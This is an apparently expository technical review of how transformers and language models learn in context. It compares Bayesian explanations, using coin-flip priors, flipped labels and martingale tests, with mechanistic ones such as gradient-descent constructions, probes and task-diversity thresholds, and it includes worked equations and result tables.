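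It is much less clear that the assumptions hold for language models. Nobody knows the distribution of tasks in web text, and Genewein and colleagues list limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs as reasons a model might fall short of the Bayesian ideal. They expect the gap to shrink as models improve.

### One rule, two priors

A learner's predictions can depend heavily on its prior. For example, two learners might both use the posterior predictive to predict a coin's flips. One believes the probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8 and considers the two equally likely. The other considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely.

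For the first learner, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by $0.8/0.2=4$, and each tail divides them by 4. After 60 heads and 40 tails the odds are $4^{20}$, or about a trillion to one, so it predicts heads with a probability of almost exactly 0.8. The second learner's posterior after $k$ heads in $n$ throws is proportional to $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$, where $\theta$ is the bias. The mean of this distribution is

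$$\frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

which comes to $61/102$, or about 0.60.

| Throws so far | Prediction with two coins in the prior | Prediction with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.7999 | 0.75 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 0.80 | 0.598 |
| 600 heads in 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.5998 |

Both learners follow the same rule, but the first is recognising and the second is learning. If the coin is one of the two, the narrow prior is an advantage, and ten throws are usually enough to tell which. If the true bias is 0.6, more data only makes the first learner more certain of a wrong answer. Its average log loss is 0.78 per throw, worse than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 50%.

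The uniform prior covers every bias but assumes that the throws are independent. If a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, the second learner would keep predicting about 0.5 forever. For a network trained on biases drawn from the whole range, Genewein and colleagues do not count a bias as substantially new just because it did not occur in training. A task is substantially new in their sense if it requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the pretraining mixture. Its prior probability is then zero, and no number of examples can raise it.

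Their experiments show that a prompt can supply evidence about the task but cannot freely replace the prior learned in pretraining. They trained networks on coins with uniformly random biases, then tried to turn them into two-coin learners by putting a prefix before the data. This failed even when they optimised the prefix as a series of arbitrary vectors instead of tokens, but some methods that changed the weights succeeded. Evidence can concentrate a uniform prior around one bias, but the two-coin learner needs one peak at 0.2 and another at 0.8.

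Many priors lie between these two. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) studies linear functions whose coefficients come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, so that the tasks form clusters. With such a prior, demonstrations simultaneously change the weight of each cluster, which resembles recognition, and shift the estimate within each cluster, which resembles learning. A language model's prior is presumably also mixed, with high peaks at familiar tasks such as sentiment analysis and some probability spread thinly elsewhere. On this view, recognition and learning differ in degree, and the question about pretraining becomes how broad a prior it produces.

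### Why prompts work although they look odd

This account has a problem, because real prompts rarely resemble pretraining text. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) tried to show that a language model can infer the task anyway. They assumed that a hidden Markov model generates each pretraining document. Such a model moves through unobserved states, each chosen at random given the one before, and each state produces a token. A latent concept $\theta$, which represents the task, sets the probabilities of moving between states and stays the same throughout a document.

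In their illustration, the concept is the Wikipedia biography, which typically goes from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. A prompt might contain the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". Each line on its own could come from a biography, but the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" would be very unusual there and adds noise to the inference.

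Xie and colleagues compare each rival concept $\theta$ with the true one, $\theta^*$. After $n$ demonstrations $S_n$ and a test input $x$, their relative weight is

$$\frac{p(\theta\mid S_n,x)}{p(\theta^*\mid S_n,x)}=\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)},\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(S_n,x\mid\theta)}{p(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)}.$$

If $r_n(\theta)$ approaches a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. Every one of the $k$ tokens in a demonstration can provide evidence against the rival, whereas the odd jumps can do only a limited amount of damage per demonstration. The model therefore finds the right concept if

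$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

for every rival. On the left, $\mathrm{KL}_j$ measures how well the $j$th token separates the two concepts on average. The terms on the right bound the damage from unusual starts and from the separators between demonstrations. Under this condition, and some assumptions about regularity, the prediction becomes optimal as the number of demonstrations grows. Longer demonstrations help because they add to the left side only.

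The inputs in a prompt are also evidence about the concept, which may explain the random-label results. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab argues that random labels remove only one source of evidence, and that the rest of the prompt may still be enough. This is plausible, but the theorem does not cover random labels, because it assumes that labels come from the true concept. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) also cautions that the theorem does not show that arbitrary natural-language prompts lead to Bayesian inference.

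Xie and colleagues also trained networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from a mixture of five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, both for transformers and for LSTMs, an older type of network. Demonstrations did not help when the training text contained only one concept, or when the prompts came from five new concepts. So these networks resembled the learner with two coins. Learning anything more general would have helped them little during training, because the data contained only five concepts.

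A less expected result is that, on one version of the data, a 16-layer transformer reached 85% accuracy with 64 demonstrations, while an LSTM a quarter of its size reached 96%. Their losses on held-out text were almost equal (1.33 and 1.35). The derivation from log loss may explain this. A low loss requires a model to predict well on sequences that are common in training, but prompts with unnatural jumps are so rare there that two models can treat them differently with almost no effect on their loss.

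### How fast should flipped labels win?

The prior also determines how soon a reasoner should accept flipped labels. Suppose it considers the usual meaning of "positive" 1,000 times more probable than a swap, and expects 95% of labels to be right under either reading. A good review labelled "negative" then has a probability of 0.95 if the labels are swapped and 0.05 if they are not, a likelihood ratio of 19. After $n$ such examples, the odds in favour of the usual meaning are

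$$\frac{1000}{19^n}.$$

The odds against the swap are about 53 to 1 after one example and 2.8 to 1 after two. After three, they are nearly 7 to 1 in favour of the swap, so an ideal reasoner switches to it at the third example. Even with prior odds of a billion to one against the swap, it would need only eight examples.

GPT-3 was much slower: in the experiments of Wei and colleagues, its accuracy had fallen only to chance after 32 flipped examples. For an ideal reasoner to be still undecided at that point, its prior odds against a swap would have to be about $10^{41}$ to 1. Alternatively, it could start at 1,000 to 1 and treat each example as very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.24, as if labels were right 55% of the time. It might also suspect that the labels are random, but each flipped example favours a swap over random labels by $0.95/0.5=1.9$, and 32 of them favour it by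 more than 800 million to one. The chance accuracy is an average over six datasets, so GPT-3 may have switched on some and not on others. Still, none of these explanations makes GPT-3 look like a reasoner that has sensible expectations and treats the examples as independent.

The plateau that Kossen and colleagues saw with flipped labels is also hard to reconcile with this calculation, in which enough evidence overcomes any prior short of certainty. Models may give later examples less weight than earlier ones. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that evidence accumulates sublinearly in the formula that *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* fits to language models. Evidence from independent examples should add up linearly in log odds. Discounting later examples may be rational, though. If one careless annotator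 wrote all the labels, 32 mistakes are much weaker evidence of a new rule than 32 independent ones would be.

### Can any behaviour be called Bayesian?

This flexibility is also a weakness, because a defender of the Bayesian account can explain slow switching by a strong prior, a small likelihood ratio or correlated examples, and fast switching by the opposite. In a weak sense, every language model is Bayesian, because it assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens and each of its predictions is a conditional probability under that distribution.

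A Bayesian formula that fits the data well does not settle the question either. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derived a formula for how predictions improve with more examples, with fitted terms for the task priors and the efficiency of learning. On GPT-2 models it was easier to interpret than existing formulas but only as accurate, so formulas that are not Bayesian can evidently fit the same curves. A real test of the Bayesian account needs either a prior fixed in advance or a prediction that holds for every reasonable prior.

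*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests one consequence of the view that in-context learning is Bayesian. Statisticians call data exchangeable when their order carries no information, as with coin throws. Bruno de Finetti proved, roughly, that a predictor that treats data as exchangeable behaves as if it were updating a prior. Such a predictor must have the martingale property, which means that its forecast does not change, on average, when it is given more data sampled from its own predictions.

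The learner with the uniform prior has this property. After 60 heads in 100 throws it predicts heads with probability $61/102$. If it imagines one more throw, its forecast rises to $62/103$ after a head and falls to $61/103$ after a tail. The average is

$$\frac{61}{102}\cdot\frac{62}{103}+\frac{41}{102}\cdot\frac{61}{103}=\frac{61}{102},$$

exactly what it was before.

Falck and colleagues had Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models extend a dataset with their own predictions. Given 50 coin throws, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often did not. Deviations were more frequent when they generated 100. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main experiment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The choice of prior for comparison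 hardly mattered, since in one case two different priors gave almost identical ranges.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The long coin sequences are weak evidence for this, because small errors compound. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. The paper gives a similar argument for concentrating on short sequences. The failures with normally distributed numbers are stronger evidence.

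Even so, the test is about exchangeable data, and ordinary text is not exchangeable. An ideal predictor of web text could reasonably assign some probability to a list of numbers drifting or a new topic starting. Xie and colleagues' ideal predictor would not be exchangeable either, since the order of tokens matters in a hidden Markov model. So the results show that these models do not treat a list of independent observations as a statistician would, but not that they fail to approximate the posterior predictive for their pretraining text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been instruction-tuned, which the derivation from log loss does not cover.

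Later coin experiments give conflicting results on how well models update. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models often start with a skewed prior but update it in a broadly Bayesian way. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 throws, one per turn of a conversation. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger ones often moved towards 0 or 1, even when the true bias was 0.25 or 0.75. A skewed prior cannot easily explain the larger models' overconfidence, because 100 throws should outweigh any prior that gives the true bias a fair chance. How the throws are presented may affect how well models update.

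Li and colleagues tested this more directly. A prediction does not reveal how much evidence lies behind it. The learner with the uniform prior predicts 0.5 after one head in two throws and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the first prediction to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. Li and colleagues therefore added $m$ new throws, usually 16, and measured how strongly the model's answer still depended on the old proportion of heads ($a$) and how strongly on the new one ($S$). The weight of the old belief, counted in new throws, is

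$$w=m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

For a Bayesian observer who has seen 64 throws, $w$ is 64 however strong its prior was, and it should make no difference whether the prompt lists the throws or gives only the totals. In nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 throws were worth between 20 and 53 new ones when the prompt listed them and between 9 and 151 when it gave only totals. Larger models came no closer to 64. The result also depended on the wording of the question. In the largest model, the same totals were worth 9 new throws when the question was about the expected number of heads in the next hundred throws, and 25 when it was about the probability of heads on the next throw.

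These results are harder to explain by choosing a convenient prior, because one posterior should give consistent answers to both questions. Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate the weight of their evidence afresh from the text each time, rather than keeping a count. When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they first wrote down the totals, and the 64 throws then carried the weight of 58 to 67 throws in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count.

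Among newer commercial models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the list and the totals a weight near 64, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. Li and colleagues could see only the models' replies, and Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, so a correct weight may come from counting in written reasoning. This is also a way to learn from examples, but it differs from the single forward pass that the derivation describes.

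## Can a transformer acquire a learning algorithm by training?

Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch on their own tasks know exactly which mappings it has seen, and can compare its predictions with those of known learning algorithms. Such experiments give strong evidence that training can produce a learning algorithm, but it is much less clear that this happens in language models.

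### Training on random functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, began with linear functions of 20 numbers. For each training prompt, they drew 20 coefficients $w$ and a series of inputs $x_1,x_2,\dots$ from normal distributions. They computed each label $y_i=w^\top x_i$ by multiplying each input number by its coefficient and adding the results. The transformer read $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$ and had to predict each label from its input and the earlier pairs. It had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and was not trained on any text. Training used 32 million prompts, each with a new function. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes this procedure as "learning a learning algorithm from data".

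Garg and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the network on new functions. Least squares, the standard method for this problem, picks the coefficients that minimize the squared error on the examples. Twenty noiseless examples determine 20 coefficients, so least squares makes no error with 20 or more. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. With fewer than 20 examples, when even the best possible predictor makes errors, the transformer performed about as well as least squares.

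Memorised functions cannot explain these results. Even the best match among all 32 million coefficient vectors from the network's training would give an error of about 0.2. Training on only 10,000 distinct vectors gave a similarly low error, although the best match among those would give an error of about 0.5. So the network must have used the examples to compute something it had not stored.

Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on three harder classes of function, again with 20 input numbers. The first was sparse linear functions, in which only three of the 20 coefficients were nonzero. The usual method for such problems is Lasso, which adds a penalty to least squares that pushes coefficients towards zero. The second was decision trees, which here reached an answer through a series of four yes-or-no questions about the input. XGBoost is a widely used program that combines many such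 trees. The third was small neural networks with 100 hidden units.

| Function class | Examples | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 0.02 | 0 (least squares) |
| Linear | 40 | 0.0006 | 0 (least squares) |
| Sparse linear | 5 | 0.58 | 0.62 (Lasso) |
| Sparse linear | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision trees | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
| Small neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a network of the same shape, trained on the examples) |

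The result for trees is impressive, but the comparison is a little unfair to XGBoost. The transformer had been trained on trees of exactly this kind, which branch only on whether an input number is positive. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost just the signs of the numbers, its error halved to 0.31. Some of the transformer's remaining advantage probably also comes from having trained on the same sort of tree, which, in the terms of the Bayesian account, gave it a prior that suited the test.

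They also tested the linear network on inputs unlike those in its training data. In one test, each coordinate had the same sign in every example, but the new input could have different signs. A method that relies on similar examples would do badly here, but the transformer's error was only 0.004 after 40 examples. It also performed well when all the inputs lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace. When the labels contained noise, which was absent from training, its error stayed close to that of least squares except near 20 examples. It performed much worse when the scale changed. Tripling the inputs raised its error after 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.58, and dividing them by three raised it to 0.30. Tripling the coefficients instead raised it only to 0.028. So the network had learned a procedure for linear regression that works for a certain range of inputs.

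A transformer doesn't always learn such an algorithm easily. Garg and colleagues started training with short prompts and functions of only five numbers, then gradually increased the prompt length and the number of inputs. Without this curriculum, the loss on functions of 50 numbers barely fell in 500,000 training steps.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

These experiments show how well the network predicts, but not how it does so. One simple mechanism that would work is gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks. It changes a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved that one attention layer with suitable weights can carry out one such step on the examples in its prompt.

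The idea is easiest to follow with a single input number. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, and the new input is 3. The model to fit is $y=wx$, and half the summed squared error is

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i (wx_i-y_i)^2,\qquad L'(w)=\sum_i (wx_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

Gradient descent with step size $s$ replaces $w$ by $w-sL'(w)$. Starting from $w=0$ with a step of 0.2, this gives

$$w=s\sum_i x_iy_i=0.2\,(1\cdot 2+2\cdot 4)=2,$$

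and the prediction for 3 is 6. Least squares gives the same weight, $\sum x_iy_i/\sum x_i^2=10/5=2$.

Now write the prediction for a new input $x'$ in one line:

$$wx'=s\sum_i (x_i x')\,y_i .$$

This has the form of an attention layer. Such a layer computes three vectors from each token, a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values weighted by their scores. Here the query is 3, the keys are the inputs 1 and 2, and the values are the labels 2 and 4. The scores are 3 and 6, the weighted sum is $3\cdot2+6\cdot4=30$, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 6. Before adding up the values, ordinary attention uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Von Oswald and colleagues left out the softmax, which gives what is called linear attention.

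Their exact construction stores each pair as one token $(x_i,y_i)$ and the new input as $(3,0)$. With a starting weight of $w_0=0$, the matrices for keys, queries and values and the final projection are

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\w_0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=0.2\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The minus sign in $W_V$ turns the last token into $(3,-6)$, and the network flips the sign when it reads out the answer. The minus sign is there because the layer also updates the examples. It subtracts from each label what the new weight predicts, so the labels 2 and 4 both become 0. In a harder problem, the next layer could take another gradient step on whatever was left over. A stack of layers can therefore carry out a series of steps without changing the network's own weights.

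A single step reaches the exact answer here only because 0.2 happens to equal $1/\sum x_i^2$. If the examples were $(2,4)$ and $(4,8)$, the same layer would compute a weight of 8 and predict 24. With more than one input number, a single step usually does not reach the exact answer even with the best step size, because the error is steeper in some directions than in others.

All this shows only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a transformer needs specific weights to implement an algorithm, and that whether training can find them is a separate question. Von Oswald and colleagues answer it convincingly for the one-layer case. They trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples each, and compared it with one step of gradient descent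 at the best step size. The two had the same loss and made nearly the same predictions. After a correction for scale, the trained weights visibly matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that worked just as well. When the inputs grew beyond the training range, both got worse in the same way, as expected with a fixed step size.

Deeper networks were more accurate than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step, which partly corrects for the uneven steepness. When they put ordinary feed-forward layers before the attention layer, the network could also fit sine waves, apparently by taking a gradient step on the features those layers computed. Networks with softmax attention still resembled the construction, but less closely.

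In a further experiment, von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network with each input and its label in separate tokens, as they would be in a language model's prompt, rather than packed into one. The first layer apparently learned to copy each label next to its input, and the second took the gradient step. The researchers connect this copying with the induction heads that others had found in language models.

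### Which algorithm did training find?

If several algorithms give almost the same predictions, good accuracy cannot show which one a network uses. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) therefore examines problems with fewer examples than unknown coefficients, where many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly and each algorithm produces a different one.

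Many coefficient vectors fit a single example with input $(1,1)$ and label 2, including $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Least squares, in its usual form, picks the smallest vector that fits, $(1,1)$. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large coefficients, and with $\lambda=1$ it picks about $(0.67,0.67)$. One gradient step of size 0.1 from zero on half the squared error reaches $(0.2,0.2)$. For the new input $(1,0)$, the three methods predict 1, 0.67 and 0.2, so a network's prediction can help identify which method it uses.

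To measure agreement between two algorithms $A_1$ and $A_2$, Akyürek and colleagues averaged the squared difference between their predictions over many random datasets $D$ and new inputs $x'$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A_1(D)(x')-A_2(D)(x'))^2\big].$$

As a second measure, they found the coefficients that best explained a network's predictions and compared them with the coefficients from each algorithm. On noiseless problems with eight inputs, a 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares for almost every number of examples. Nearest neighbours, ridge regression and a single gradient step were clearly worse matches for the transformer.

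The algorithm that a network matched best depended on the network's depth. Networks with one layer were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close in absolute terms. Ridge regression fitted best for networks with two to four layers, and least squares fitted best from about eight layers. Since the data had no noise, ridge regression's penalty on large coefficients had no statistical benefit, so the smaller networks apparently used an approximation that took less computation because they could not compute the better answer.

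Noise changed the match as well, in a way that ties these results to the Bayesian account. If the true coefficients come from a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$ and the labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior predictive has the same mean as the prediction of ridge regression with

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

This penalty also best matched the transformer for every combination of $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ that Akyürek and colleagues tried. So a network can approximate Bayesian inference and run a textbook learning algorithm at the same time, because the two are the same calculation for this prior.

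Matching outputs do not fully establish which method a network uses. Gradient descent from zero, if run long enough, reaches the same smallest vector that least squares picks, so a deep network could get there by many small steps or by a more direct route. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, rather than gradient descent. This may conflict less than it seems with the work of von Oswald and colleagues, because the variant of gradient descent they fitted to their deeper networks also corrects for curvature. Plain gradient descent describes only the shallowest networks well.

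Akyürek and colleagues also trained small auxiliary models, called probes, to recover two quantities from the network's hidden states. One was $X^\top y$, the sum of each input times its label, which both gradient descent and ridge regression use as an intermediate step. The other was the final coefficient vector. The probes could recover the first from around layer 7 and the second from around layer 12, in the expected order. They did much worse on a control network whose coefficients never changed and which therefore had nothing to learn from its prompt. But a probe can recover information that a network never uses, and Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

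### Functions outside the training mixture

Garg and colleagues changed the inputs, the noise and the scale, but with one exception they tested each transformer on the class of function it had trained on. The transformer trained to learn small neural networks also learned linear functions, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. Linear functions were a special case of its training class, though, because a neural network of that type can represent any linear function exactly with two hidden units.

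Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer of the same size on mixtures of functions and tested it further outside its training classes. When half of the training functions were dense (all 20 coefficients in use) and half were sparse (only two in use), it did almost as well on each kind as a transformer trained on that kind alone. It could evidently identify the kind of function from the examples. The transformers trained on only one kind did badly on the other, even though both kinds were linear.

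The sharper test used functions of one variable. A network trained on straight lines and cosine waves fitted either of them well. When Yadlowsky and colleagues added a line and a wave together, its predictions stayed reasonable as long as one of the two dominated. When both contributed substantially, the predictions became erratic and bore little relation to the examples in the prompt. The waves in training had an average frequency of 1. The network handled fairly rare frequencies but failed on extreme ones that had hardly occurred among a billion training functions.

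The derivation from log loss makes these failures unsurprising (for squared error, the best prediction is the mean of the posterior predictive). Every training function was either a line or a wave, without noise, so points from a sum of the two soon rule out every function in the prior. Bayes' rule then gives no answer, and because no such prompt occurred in training, the loss never penalized the network for bad predictions on one. The network resembles the learner who knows only two coins, except that its list consists of whole families of functions. It does learn within a family, because it can fit a line or a wave that it has never seen. But nothing in these experiments suggests that it learned a general method for fitting curves, which would have handled the sum easily.

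If language models learn in context in the same way, the range of tasks they can learn depends on how much of the space of tasks pretraining covered, and web text covers a great deal of it. But it is hard to say what the families are in natural language, or what it would mean to add two of them together. Yadlowsky and colleagues also tried a small step towards language modelling, sorting the numbers into bins and treating each bin as a token, but they could not reduce the loss by much.

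### Do language models run gradient descent?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two claims. The weaker claim is that, for a given task, there are some transformer weights with which in-context learning amounts to gradient descent. The constructions prove this for linear regression. The stronger claim is that the weights produced by pretraining on text work this way for any well-defined task. Networks trained only on regression, with prompts that contain only input-output pairs, provide little support for the stronger claim.

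Some of their objections concern the construction itself, whose key and query matrices are almost entirely zeros. At the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This argument seems weak because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only the products of certain matrices have to match, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product. Shen and colleagues also observe that GPT-J's weights kept changing during a stretch of training in which its in-context learning stayed about the same. That rules out a single special set of weights, but many different sets could implement the same algorithm.

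Shen and colleagues' argument about order is better. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news articles with topic labels in ten different orders, its predictions changed considerably. They changed more than the predictions of copies fine-tuned on the same examples, even when the fine-tuning used variants of gradient descent that are somewhat sensitive to order. In-context learning in this model is therefore not exactly gradient descent on the whole set of examples, but it could still be something close to it. Each token in a language model can attend only to earlier ones. Under that restriction, a stack of the layers that von Oswald and colleagues constructed would also depend on order, because the stack would correct the first example without using the later ones.

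Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on four classification datasets. They gave the model one to eight examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared the ten most probable next tokens. Two prompts with the same examples in a different order agreed much more with each other than either did with the fine-tuned model. In-context learning was also usually more accurate. On the news articles, fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.42 with eight examples and 0.69 with 512, and the prompt roughly matched the higher figure with far fewer examples. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model recognises the task and uses what it has already learned about it, as Pan and colleagues had described.

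These comparisons are evidence against the idea that a prompt does the same thing as fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence against the mechanism of von Oswald and colleagues, in which gradient descent acts on a small model that exists only in the hidden states. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned just the value matrix of a single layer as a stand-in for that small model, but they could not check every place it might be, and they conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. A language model that doesn't use gradient descent may still use another learning algorithm.

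### Context as a weight update

A more recent theorem applies to real transformers without special assumptions about their weights. In a transformer, a small feed-forward network follows each attention layer. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) proves that a context has the same effect on this pair of layers as a change to the feed-forward weights.

The proof is short. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. Let $a$ be the output of the attention layer for the current token without the context, and $a_C$ its output with the context. The network then computes $Wa_C$. It would get the same result from $a$ if its weights were $W+\Delta W$, with

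$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

because $a^\top a=\lVert a\rVert^2$ and so $\Delta W\,a=W(a_C-a)$. This works whenever $a$ is not zero. The update is a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, and Dherin and colleagues show that it is the smallest change that makes the inputs to the rest of the network match. They also extend the result to stacks of layers with the shortcut connections that real transformers have.

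The theorem is almost trivial when the matrices are replaced by single numbers. If $W=3$, $a=2$ and $a_C=5$, the network with the context computes $3\cdot5=15$. Without the context, it would need a weight of 7.5 to get the same answer, since $7.5\cdot2=15$. The change from 3 to 7.5 is the implicit update. It correctly describes the effect of the context, but it is never carried out, and it doesn't guarantee that 15 is a good answer.

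Dherin and colleagues also describe the updates, as the context grows token by token, as a form of gradient descent. Here too the equivalence is easier to achieve than it sounds. Any sequence of changes $W_{i+1}=W_i+G_i$ consists of gradient steps of size $h$ on the losses

$$L_i(W)=-\frac1h\operatorname{trace}(G_i^\top W),$$

because the gradient of $L_i$ is $-G_i/h$. The loss is defined by the change that took place, so it need not have anything to do with errors on a task. They acknowledge this in a remark, and also that the result holds for any prompt, with or without examples, and for any weights, including those of an untrained network. A transformer with random weights that reads random tokens therefore performs "implicit gradient descent" in this sense, and it learns nothing.

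The implicit update also differs from an ordinary learning algorithm, which produces one predictor and uses it for every new input. The update $\Delta W$ depends on the current token through $a$ and $a_C$, so it generally differs for each new input. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, by contrast, the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ produce the weight 2 for any new input.

Showing that an implicit update amounts to useful learning requires evidence that it reduces the error on the task. Dherin and colleagues provide some for networks trained on linear functions. They report that the implicit updates progress much as fine-tuning does, even with softmax attention. For linear attention, they can also choose weights that make the implicit gradient equal the gradient of the squared error on the examples, which reproduces the single gradient step of von Oswald and colleagues. Training has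 to find the particular weights that make the update useful.

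## Which training data produce a learner rather than a store of tasks?

Whether training finds useful weights depends heavily on the data. Garg and colleagues normally gave their transformer a new function in every prompt, so remembering old ones could not help it. Text repeats many tasks, so a network could in principle just store them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied the cases in between. They trained transformers on a fixed list of linear functions and varied its length.

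### A threshold in the number of tasks

Each function had eight coefficients, drawn once from a normal distribution with variance 1 and then fixed. A prompt contained up to 16 examples of one function from the list, and the labels had noise of variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. The researchers tested the trained network on functions from the list and on new ones drawn from the same normal distribution, and compared its predictions with those of two ideal predictors.

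One ideal predictor assumes that the list is complete. It is the posterior predictive for a prior that contains only the $M$ listed functions, and it estimates the coefficients as

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

Raventós and colleagues call it dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. The other is ridge regression with a penalty of $\sigma^2$, which is optimal if the coefficients can be anything the normal distribution produces:

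$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

Here $X$ contains the inputs and $y$ the labels. Suppose each function has a single coefficient, the list contains only the coefficients 1 and −1, and the true coefficient is 0.5. After the example $x=1$, $y=0.5$, dMMSE puts 98% of its weight on the coefficient 1 and estimates 0.96, while ridge regression estimates $0.5/1.25=0.4$. After four such examples, ridge regression estimates 0.47. dMMSE estimates 1.00 because the added examples increase its weight on the wrong function, much as the learner who knew only two coins became more confident in a wrong answer.

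With up to about 64 functions on the list, the transformer's error closely matched that of dMMSE, so it did very well on listed functions and badly on new ones. With longer lists, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. The researchers then trained on more prompts without adding functions. With up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) functions, the transformer learned the list better, as expected when each function appears more often. With $2^{15}$ (32,768) or more, extra training made it more like ridge regression, even though it had already trained on up to about 4,000 prompts per function.

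The threshold therefore marks where further training switches from pushing the network toward storing tasks to pushing it toward general learning. A network below the threshold can still do fairly well on new functions if training stops early enough, which may be why Garg and colleagues got good results with only 10,000 training functions.

This result is hard to reconcile with the derivation from log loss (or its equivalent for squared error). For any finite list, dMMSE has the lowest possible training loss, so a network above the threshold handles new functions only because it does not reach that minimum. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference on the pretraining distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning. The network still behaves like a Bayesian, but its prior is the distribution that generated the list, not the list itself.

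To test whether the network had only an approximate memory of the list, the researchers replaced each listed function in dMMSE with a small cloud of similar functions and chose the best cloud size. The transformer still did better on new functions than this modified dMMSE. They also trained a smaller transformer four times as long, and its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 functions. Too little training therefore does not obviously explain the result either, though even longer training might still change it.

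The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. The number of functions needed to cover the space densely grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the network cannot have relied on the list being dense. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can store more.

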